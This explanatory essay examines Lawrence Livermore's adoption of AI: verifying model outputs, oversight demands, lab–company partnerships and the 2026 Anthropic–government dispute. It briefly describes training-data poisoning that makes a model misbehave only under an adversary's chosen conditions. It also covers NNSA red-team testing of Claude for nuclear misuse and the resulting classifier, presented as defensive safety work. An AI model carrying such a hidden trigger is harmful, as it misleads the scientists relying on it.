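Testing an AI's output by experiment works well when the experiment is possible and the question is about a physical fact. Researchers can test whether a redesigned antibody binds to the virus, and an engineer can load a printed part until it breaks. Even then, trust takes time. In *Brian Spears and Pamela Isom*, a 2024 episode of the podcast AI or Not, Spears said that his team had worked on its fusion models for six to eight years before it could do something really new with them. He also said that the ignition model had been right about the next half-dozen repeats, which would be stronger evidence than a single success, but he gave no figures.

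The United States no longer does the final experiment for a nuclear weapon, which is to detonate it. The substitutes provide less information about an aged or redesigned weapon the more it differs from anything the country has tested. Budil's wish that cautious weapons staff would adopt AI faster is hard to reconcile with this, since the fusion team needed years to build up trust even with a laser they could fire again.

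Other questions have no known answer to compare with the AI's. An experiment can show that an AI-designed virus works, but the safety problem begins once it does. Fairness depends partly on what people think is just. No one can rerun a foreign attack to check whether an AI model interpreted the warning signs correctly. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, was especially worried about this last use. In Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, he said that many people think of AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", which it isn't.

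In the 2024 podcast, Spears said LLNL shares its models and data by default but holds back those that could help someone make a biological agent or a weapon. Deciding what to withhold requires judgement about people and consequences, and he acknowledged that this puts "a big burden" on the laboratory.

### What they told California's lawmakers

Brian Giera and his colleagues wrote *AI in Eight Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2025) to explain trust in AI to state lawmakers. Giera said in the Livermore Lab Foundation's announcement that they wrote it because AI policy decisions are urgent and "often lack shared technical grounding". Most American AI investment goes to California, so the state's rules affect much of the industry. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education supported the primer. The foundation is an affiliate of the state's Chamber of Commerce, whose members have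 a stake in those rules. But the primer endorses no bills, and it notes that many AI companies do poorly on a Stanford index of transparency.

The primer defines AI as computational tools that find patterns in data, solve specific problems and generate human-like output, "creating the impression of reasoning, perception, or language understanding". This is more guarded than Spears, who said of his 2024 session that "this reasoning thing is real". For a lawmaker, knowing how the tools fail matters more than this dispute, and the primer is most useful on that subject. It lists ten kinds of failure with an everyday example of each. For instance, a chatbot invents case law and misleads a court, a navigation system sends drivers down a road that has since closed, and an inspection camera, much like the one in Giera's research, stops working properly after someone improves the lighting.

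The wider risks include job losses, unequal wages, misinformation, loss of privacy, and data centres' use of power and water. Giera and colleagues also warn that giving AI more authority to make decisions can have unintended consequences. They cover this in one sentence, although it is the risk most relevant to Livermore's plans for teams of AI agents.

On governance, they pair ways of improving AI with ways of limiting the harm. For instance, they say companies that release systems quickly should have a plan for assessing risks and responding to incidents. They describe California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and another state law on disclosing training data. They also want users to learn how to check outputs, and to check more carefully when a mistake would matter more. They write that an error may be acceptable in a casual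 email but not in a legal document. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

Bhavya Kailkhura tries to establish whether a model can be trusted before anyone relies on it. In LLNL's *Bhavya Kailkhura profile*, he argues that more capable AI needs more scrutiny because it may fail in "unfamiliar ways". His group stress-tests models and tries to align them with the laboratory's scientific and security goals. The profile also lists uncertainty quantification, or estimating how far off a prediction might be, among his interests. The stress tests fill a gap in Spears's approach, because an adversary who poisons the training data could make a model behave normally in every routine experiment and go wrong only in circumstances the adversary has chosen.

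### Which of these promises are in writing?

Tri-Valley CAREs, the local watchdog group, accepts that LLNL and the Department of Energy have promised human oversight, but says the promise is too vague for nuclear work. The group wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent verification and validation, a record of the uncertainty, and someone accountable if an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong.

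Its examples are mostly about workplace safety, where a mistake could do harm long before it affected a weapon. An AI summary of a building's safety records might leave out a hazard or rely on an old document, and workers could then start a job with the wrong protective equipment. In an emergency, a model might underestimate a release of hazardous material or misread a change in the wind. The group doesn't cite a case of this happening. But Genesis plans to use AI for safety planning at high-hazard weapons sites, and Scientific American found that the programme's outlines describe the aim as "streamlining production" and "removing red tape". Spears's assurance that existing safeguards will stay in place is less comforting if AI helps to write the safety plans.

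Some published rules partly meet this demand. Under the Department of Energy's policy on generative AI, users "bear ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy of any output they rely on and must check it, more carefully where the risk is greater. This makes Diachin's principle a rule, but the check isn't independent because the person who used the AI does it. The rule could also put the blame on an employee when a manager chose the tool and the deadline left no time to check its output. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* goes further for national security systems by requiring rigorous testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

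Outside reviewers are harder to find. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, issued a directive, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that covers only the board's own staff. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, asked the NNSA and several military bodies for a common way to assess the risks of AI in stockpile stewardship. LLNL promises "trust, validation and responsible use" on its AI page but sets out no standards there. Neither LLNL nor the NNSA appears to have replied publicly to Tri-Valley CAREs.

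The laboratory does have one strong independent check, a "red team" that challenges the director's yearly assessment of the weapons and has included outsiders. Don Haynes, who now leads national security AI at Los Alamos, served on Livermore's red team for seven years, according to his OpenAI biography. The team could question an AI-assisted judgement about a warhead, but it wouldn't normally examine the safety plan for a maintenance job, and most of its work has to stay secret. LLNL could still publish rules on when staff may use AI in a safety analysis, and who must check the result, without revealing anything about a weapon.

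## What role do they want for national laboratories beside AI companies?

Private companies built the most capable AI models that Livermore's staff now use, mostly with private money. Kim Budil thinks this should change how a national laboratory deals with business. In June 2026 she told Haelle that powerful technologies don't usually emerge "outside the government-funded sphere". She asked how laboratories could work with AI companies "not as providers but as peers".

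### From supplier to peer

Livermore has always worked with companies, but usually it either bought something from them or passed on technology it had developed itself. Budil said at OpenAI's forum the same month that working with an AI company is more like working with a university, because the company is doing research at the edge of the field and Livermore's best scientists want to join in.

Thom Mason, the Los Alamos director, compared the present with the years after the Second World War. The government had paid for nuclear energy, radar and computing, and had to work out how companies could use them. Creating the institutions for this, including the National Science Foundation, export controls and licensing, took a long time. Now companies have the technology and the government has to work out how to benefit. Mason called this the "inverse problem" and doubted that the country has as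 long to solve it.

Budil said that both sides should gain something, but said little about what. The laboratories clearly gain models they didn't have to train. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the companies, which are running short of good training data, want the laboratories' decades of experimental results and their ability to simulate things that nobody else can.

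She also wants company researchers to work at Livermore, and Livermore researchers to work inside companies, on problems that matter to both. She was happy that some former laboratory staff had gone to the private sector, but she needs others to stay and "still be at the cutting edge". A scientist who can spend a year at an AI company may have less reason to resign, but the year could also lead to a permanent job at the company, which can pay much more.

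Budil sees the same kind of relationship developing with private fusion companies, but Livermore has a much stronger position with them than with AI companies. She has described the fusion companies as "critically dependent" on Livermore, because only its laser lets them study a fuel target that ignites. An AI company that lost Livermore would still have plenty of other customers, so although the two may be peers in research, Livermore has less bargaining power.

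### What she told Congress in 2025

Budil had put much less weight on AI companies 16 months earlier, when she and three other laboratory directors testified before a House subcommittee on 12 February 2025. Her *Testimony before the Energy Subcommittee* (2025) presented AI mainly as a tool that Livermore used in its own work. She called the national laboratories "unrivaled strategic assets" in a worldwide competition for economic, technological and military leadership, and said they had to move faster. She wanted stronger partnerships with industry, largely to turn inventions into products that factories could make cheaply. She mentioned AI3's work with companies and universities, but didn't name OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer of frontier models.

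As evidence, she cited the laboratories' work in computing and design. The national laboratories then had the three fastest supercomputers on the public ranking. Livermore's El Capitan, the fastest, can reach 2.79 quintillion calculations a second. Livermore's scientists had used AI and simulation to design a shaped charge, an explosive that cuts in a chosen direction, by starting from the performance they wanted and working back to the shape. They had also helped design a cancer drug with BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics, and the first patient received it in June 2024.

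Members asked Budil mostly about fusion, the power grid and frozen funds. The transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025), contains one answer from her about AI. She gave it with nine seconds left, and it was a short version of what she told Scripps News four months later about data, experiments and design. In her opening remarks, she had said that El Capitan's 44,000 graphics processors, which are also used to train AI models, made it "an ideal machine for AI investigations".

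That is a lot of chips for a scientific computer, but xAI had already built a cluster of about 100,000 chips in 2024, so having the world's leading supercomputers no longer meant leading in AI. At the hearing, Mason said that private companies led in AI and that laboratories had to work closely with them, partly because China draws no clear line between private and government investment.

### The rules she called "dumb"

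At the OpenAI event, Budil complained that laboratories spend their time worrying about "conflict of interest and fairness of opportunity and who gets what". She called this model "just dumb in this environment" and said they should think about shared benefit instead. She didn't say which rules she would change.

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop people from making public decisions that could enrich them. A scientist who owns shares in an AI company, or hopes to work there, shouldn't help choose the company's model or judge whether that model is safe. Fair-opportunity rules make laboratories advertise chances to license their technology or join their research, so that a company can't get either one just because its executives know the director.

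The case for keeping such rules is stronger with AI companies than with most suppliers, because Livermore wants to be their customer and research partner while also studying the dangers of their products. If its scientists reported that a partner's model could help someone build a weapon, the company could lose a great deal and Livermore could lose a useful tool. If the same scientists were about to spend a year at the company, outsiders would have good reason to doubt a favourable result.

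Another reason is that taxpayers paid for the experiments, and a company with exclusive use of the resulting data could gain a lead that its rivals had no chance to compete for. House Democrats raised a related concern. According to MeriTalk, they asked Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, whether the programme would keep a diverse range of partners.

Budil may well be right that the rules are slow, and they are a poor fit for research collaborations in which neither side is buying anything. But Livermore developed the cancer drug with BridgeBio under the existing rules, and she didn't name a project they had stopped. A standard agreement open to any qualified AI company would save time without giving up much protection. Staff could disclose their shares and stay out of safety tests involving a company they had worked for or planned to join.

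### Work that no company would pay for

Budil wants laboratories to make sure the public gets benefits which "do not have a business model". Treatments for engineered diseases are an example, since hardly anyone will buy medicine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. She testified that GUIDE, a Livermore-led programme for the Pentagon, had cut the search for the first candidate drugs from years to weeks.

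This work still needs funding. At Livermore's Skyfall test site, utilities can connect real grid equipment to a simulated power network and test how it would handle a cyberattack. Budil told the subcommittee that a $7 million project there had lost its funding two weeks before the hearing. A partnership with an AI company wouldn't have replaced that money, because the company would have had little reason to pay.

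She also thinks laboratories should study how people could misuse AI and propose "reasonable mitigations" that don't slow innovation. Livermore's experts know about weapons and also use AI for research, so they can see both why a restriction is proposed and how it could hinder research. She accepted that mitigations won't prevent all misuse, because much of the knowledge is already public and some models belong to people who may not act responsibly.

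The best-documented example of this kind of work is the NNSA's work with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts began testing the company's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for nuclear purposes. The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share the approach with other AI developers. It is unclear how much of this work, if any, Livermore's scientists did.

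This is good evidence for Budil's idea of a partnership, because neither side could have done it alone. Anthropic doesn't know which nuclear details are secret, and the NNSA doesn't run a chatbot to put a filter on. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise security theatre in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*. She argues that if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, it has none to give away.

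Khlaaf is right that a filter can't protect secrets the model doesn't have. But a model could still help someone by combining published facts or fixing a mistake in their plan, and weapons experts are the most likely to recognise this. The 96% figure is harder to judge because it doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms. False alarms could also affect Livermore, whose scientists have legitimate reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else.

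Budil's condition that mitigations shouldn't slow innovation won't always be met. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes two cases from that year. In April the safety measure was itself a delay, as Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone in response. The Department lifted the restriction 18 days later. Budil's approach looks better in the June case, where experts who understood the danger might have suggested a narrower restriction.

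### OpenAI's model on a classified computer

Mason told the 2025 hearing that Los Alamos had reached an agreement to put OpenAI's "raw model weights" on Venado, a supercomputer with NVIDIA chips, in a classified environment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and a suitable computer can run the model. Mason said the arrangement would serve all three NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia). He didn't name the model, but CSIS describes it as one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

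With the weights on a government machine, scientists can ask about classified work without sending their questions to OpenAI. The company has to trust the laboratory with its most valuable property. Mason wanted this because companies may not find national security work profitable enough to do on their own, which is similar to Budil's point about public benefits.

The arrangement makes the laboratories less dependent on OpenAI from day to day, but they still can't make the next version of the model themselves. A copy on a closed machine goes out of date unless the company supplies a new one. OpenAI is a peer in that both sides contribute something rare, but it is still the laboratories' supplier for the model.

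### Claude at Livermore, and the order to stop

Livermore's arrangement with Anthropic reached many more of its staff. The company opened its Claude chatbot to the whole laboratory in July 2025, after a pilot and a March event where thousands of scientists could learn about the technology. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that up to 10,000 people would have access. They were to use Claude to analyse data, suggest hypotheses and automate routine tasks, and to work with more sensitive unclassified data once the service had the necessary approval. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit.

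Trouble came from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that was unrelated to Livermore. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it.

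*These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) named Livermore among the places where staff had been using Claude. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using it. On 2 March the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. A spokesperson told Salem (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026) that the Department of Energy was reviewing every contract with Anthropic and every use of its technology.

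Those instructions very probably applied to Livermore, since the NNSA oversees it and pays for most of its work. It isn't clear when staff lost access to Claude, or whether all of them did. A federal judge in California blocked the president's order on 26 March, and by early April government workers were hearing that they could log in again (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). But that concerned Claude for Government, and Livermore had the enterprise version, so it isn't clear whether Livermore's staff regained access.

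The judge, Rita Lin, made her final ruling on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also ruled that the Department of Energy and other agencies had acted unlawfully when they ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. Agencies may still stop using its products for lawful reasons.

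Anthropic lost a second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation made under another law. As of the Congressional Research Service's 14 October update, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude off its own systems. These rulings leave the Department of Energy free to let Livermore use Claude, but the Pentagon's ban could still complicate the work it funds at Livermore, which is roughly a tenth of the lab's total.

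The dispute exposed a problem with Budil's plan to treat AI companies as peers. A customer can usually expect a supplier to deliver what it asks for, but a peer may have its own views about how people should use its work. Anthropic had such views, and the government tried to cut it off. Livermore is a government contractor, so Budil can treat an AI company as an equal only as far as Washington lets her. Mason made the general point at the 2025 hearing when a member asked about access to laboratory computers, saying "we take direction from the Department of Energy".

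Budil didn't mention the dispute in her published interview with Haelle or at the OpenAI event, both less than four months after the order. The subject would have been awkward for her because OpenAI was the host and the Department of Energy was among the agencies Anthropic was suing. But she said at the event that Livermore was working with "many companies on different problems", and the dispute is a good reason to do so. A laboratory that can switch between several models loses less when one becomes unavailable. Running a model on its own computers, as Los Alamos does, protects a laboratory if the company withdraws, but not if the president orders the laboratory to stop using the model.

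### A bigger target for spies

CSIS supports these partnerships but warns that they give spies more ways to get in. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, which are hard but not impossible to attack. Much of the AI work takes place on less protected systems, where staff prepare data, train models and share files with outside partners. An intruder looking for a company's model weights on those systems could also find information related to nuclear weapons.

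If Livermore shares data with a company or university whose security is weaker, that partner becomes the easier target, and an attacker may not need to enter a laboratory. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. CSIS recommends checking the identity of everyone who joins the government's planned shared science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

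CSIS's most alarming idea is that the United States could mistake an ordinary theft for something worse. If hackers looking for commercial AI secrets broke into a system connected with nuclear weapons work, officials might think the hackers were preparing an attack on the deterrent and respond much more strongly. CSIS offers no case of this happening, and officials would presumably look for other evidence before they acted. Theft itself is the more immediate concern, since OpenAI has already reported breaches by people looking for details of its models.

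Budil's proposals could add to this risk, because every exchange of staff or data creates another person or connection to protect. She hasn't suggested relaxing security. Her 2025 testimony described layers of control over who can reach sensitive people, places and information at Livermore, and she told the subcommittee that no foreign nationals had access to classified research or its networks. Those controls protect what is inside the laboratory, but once its data is on a company's computers, Livermore also has to rely on the company's security.
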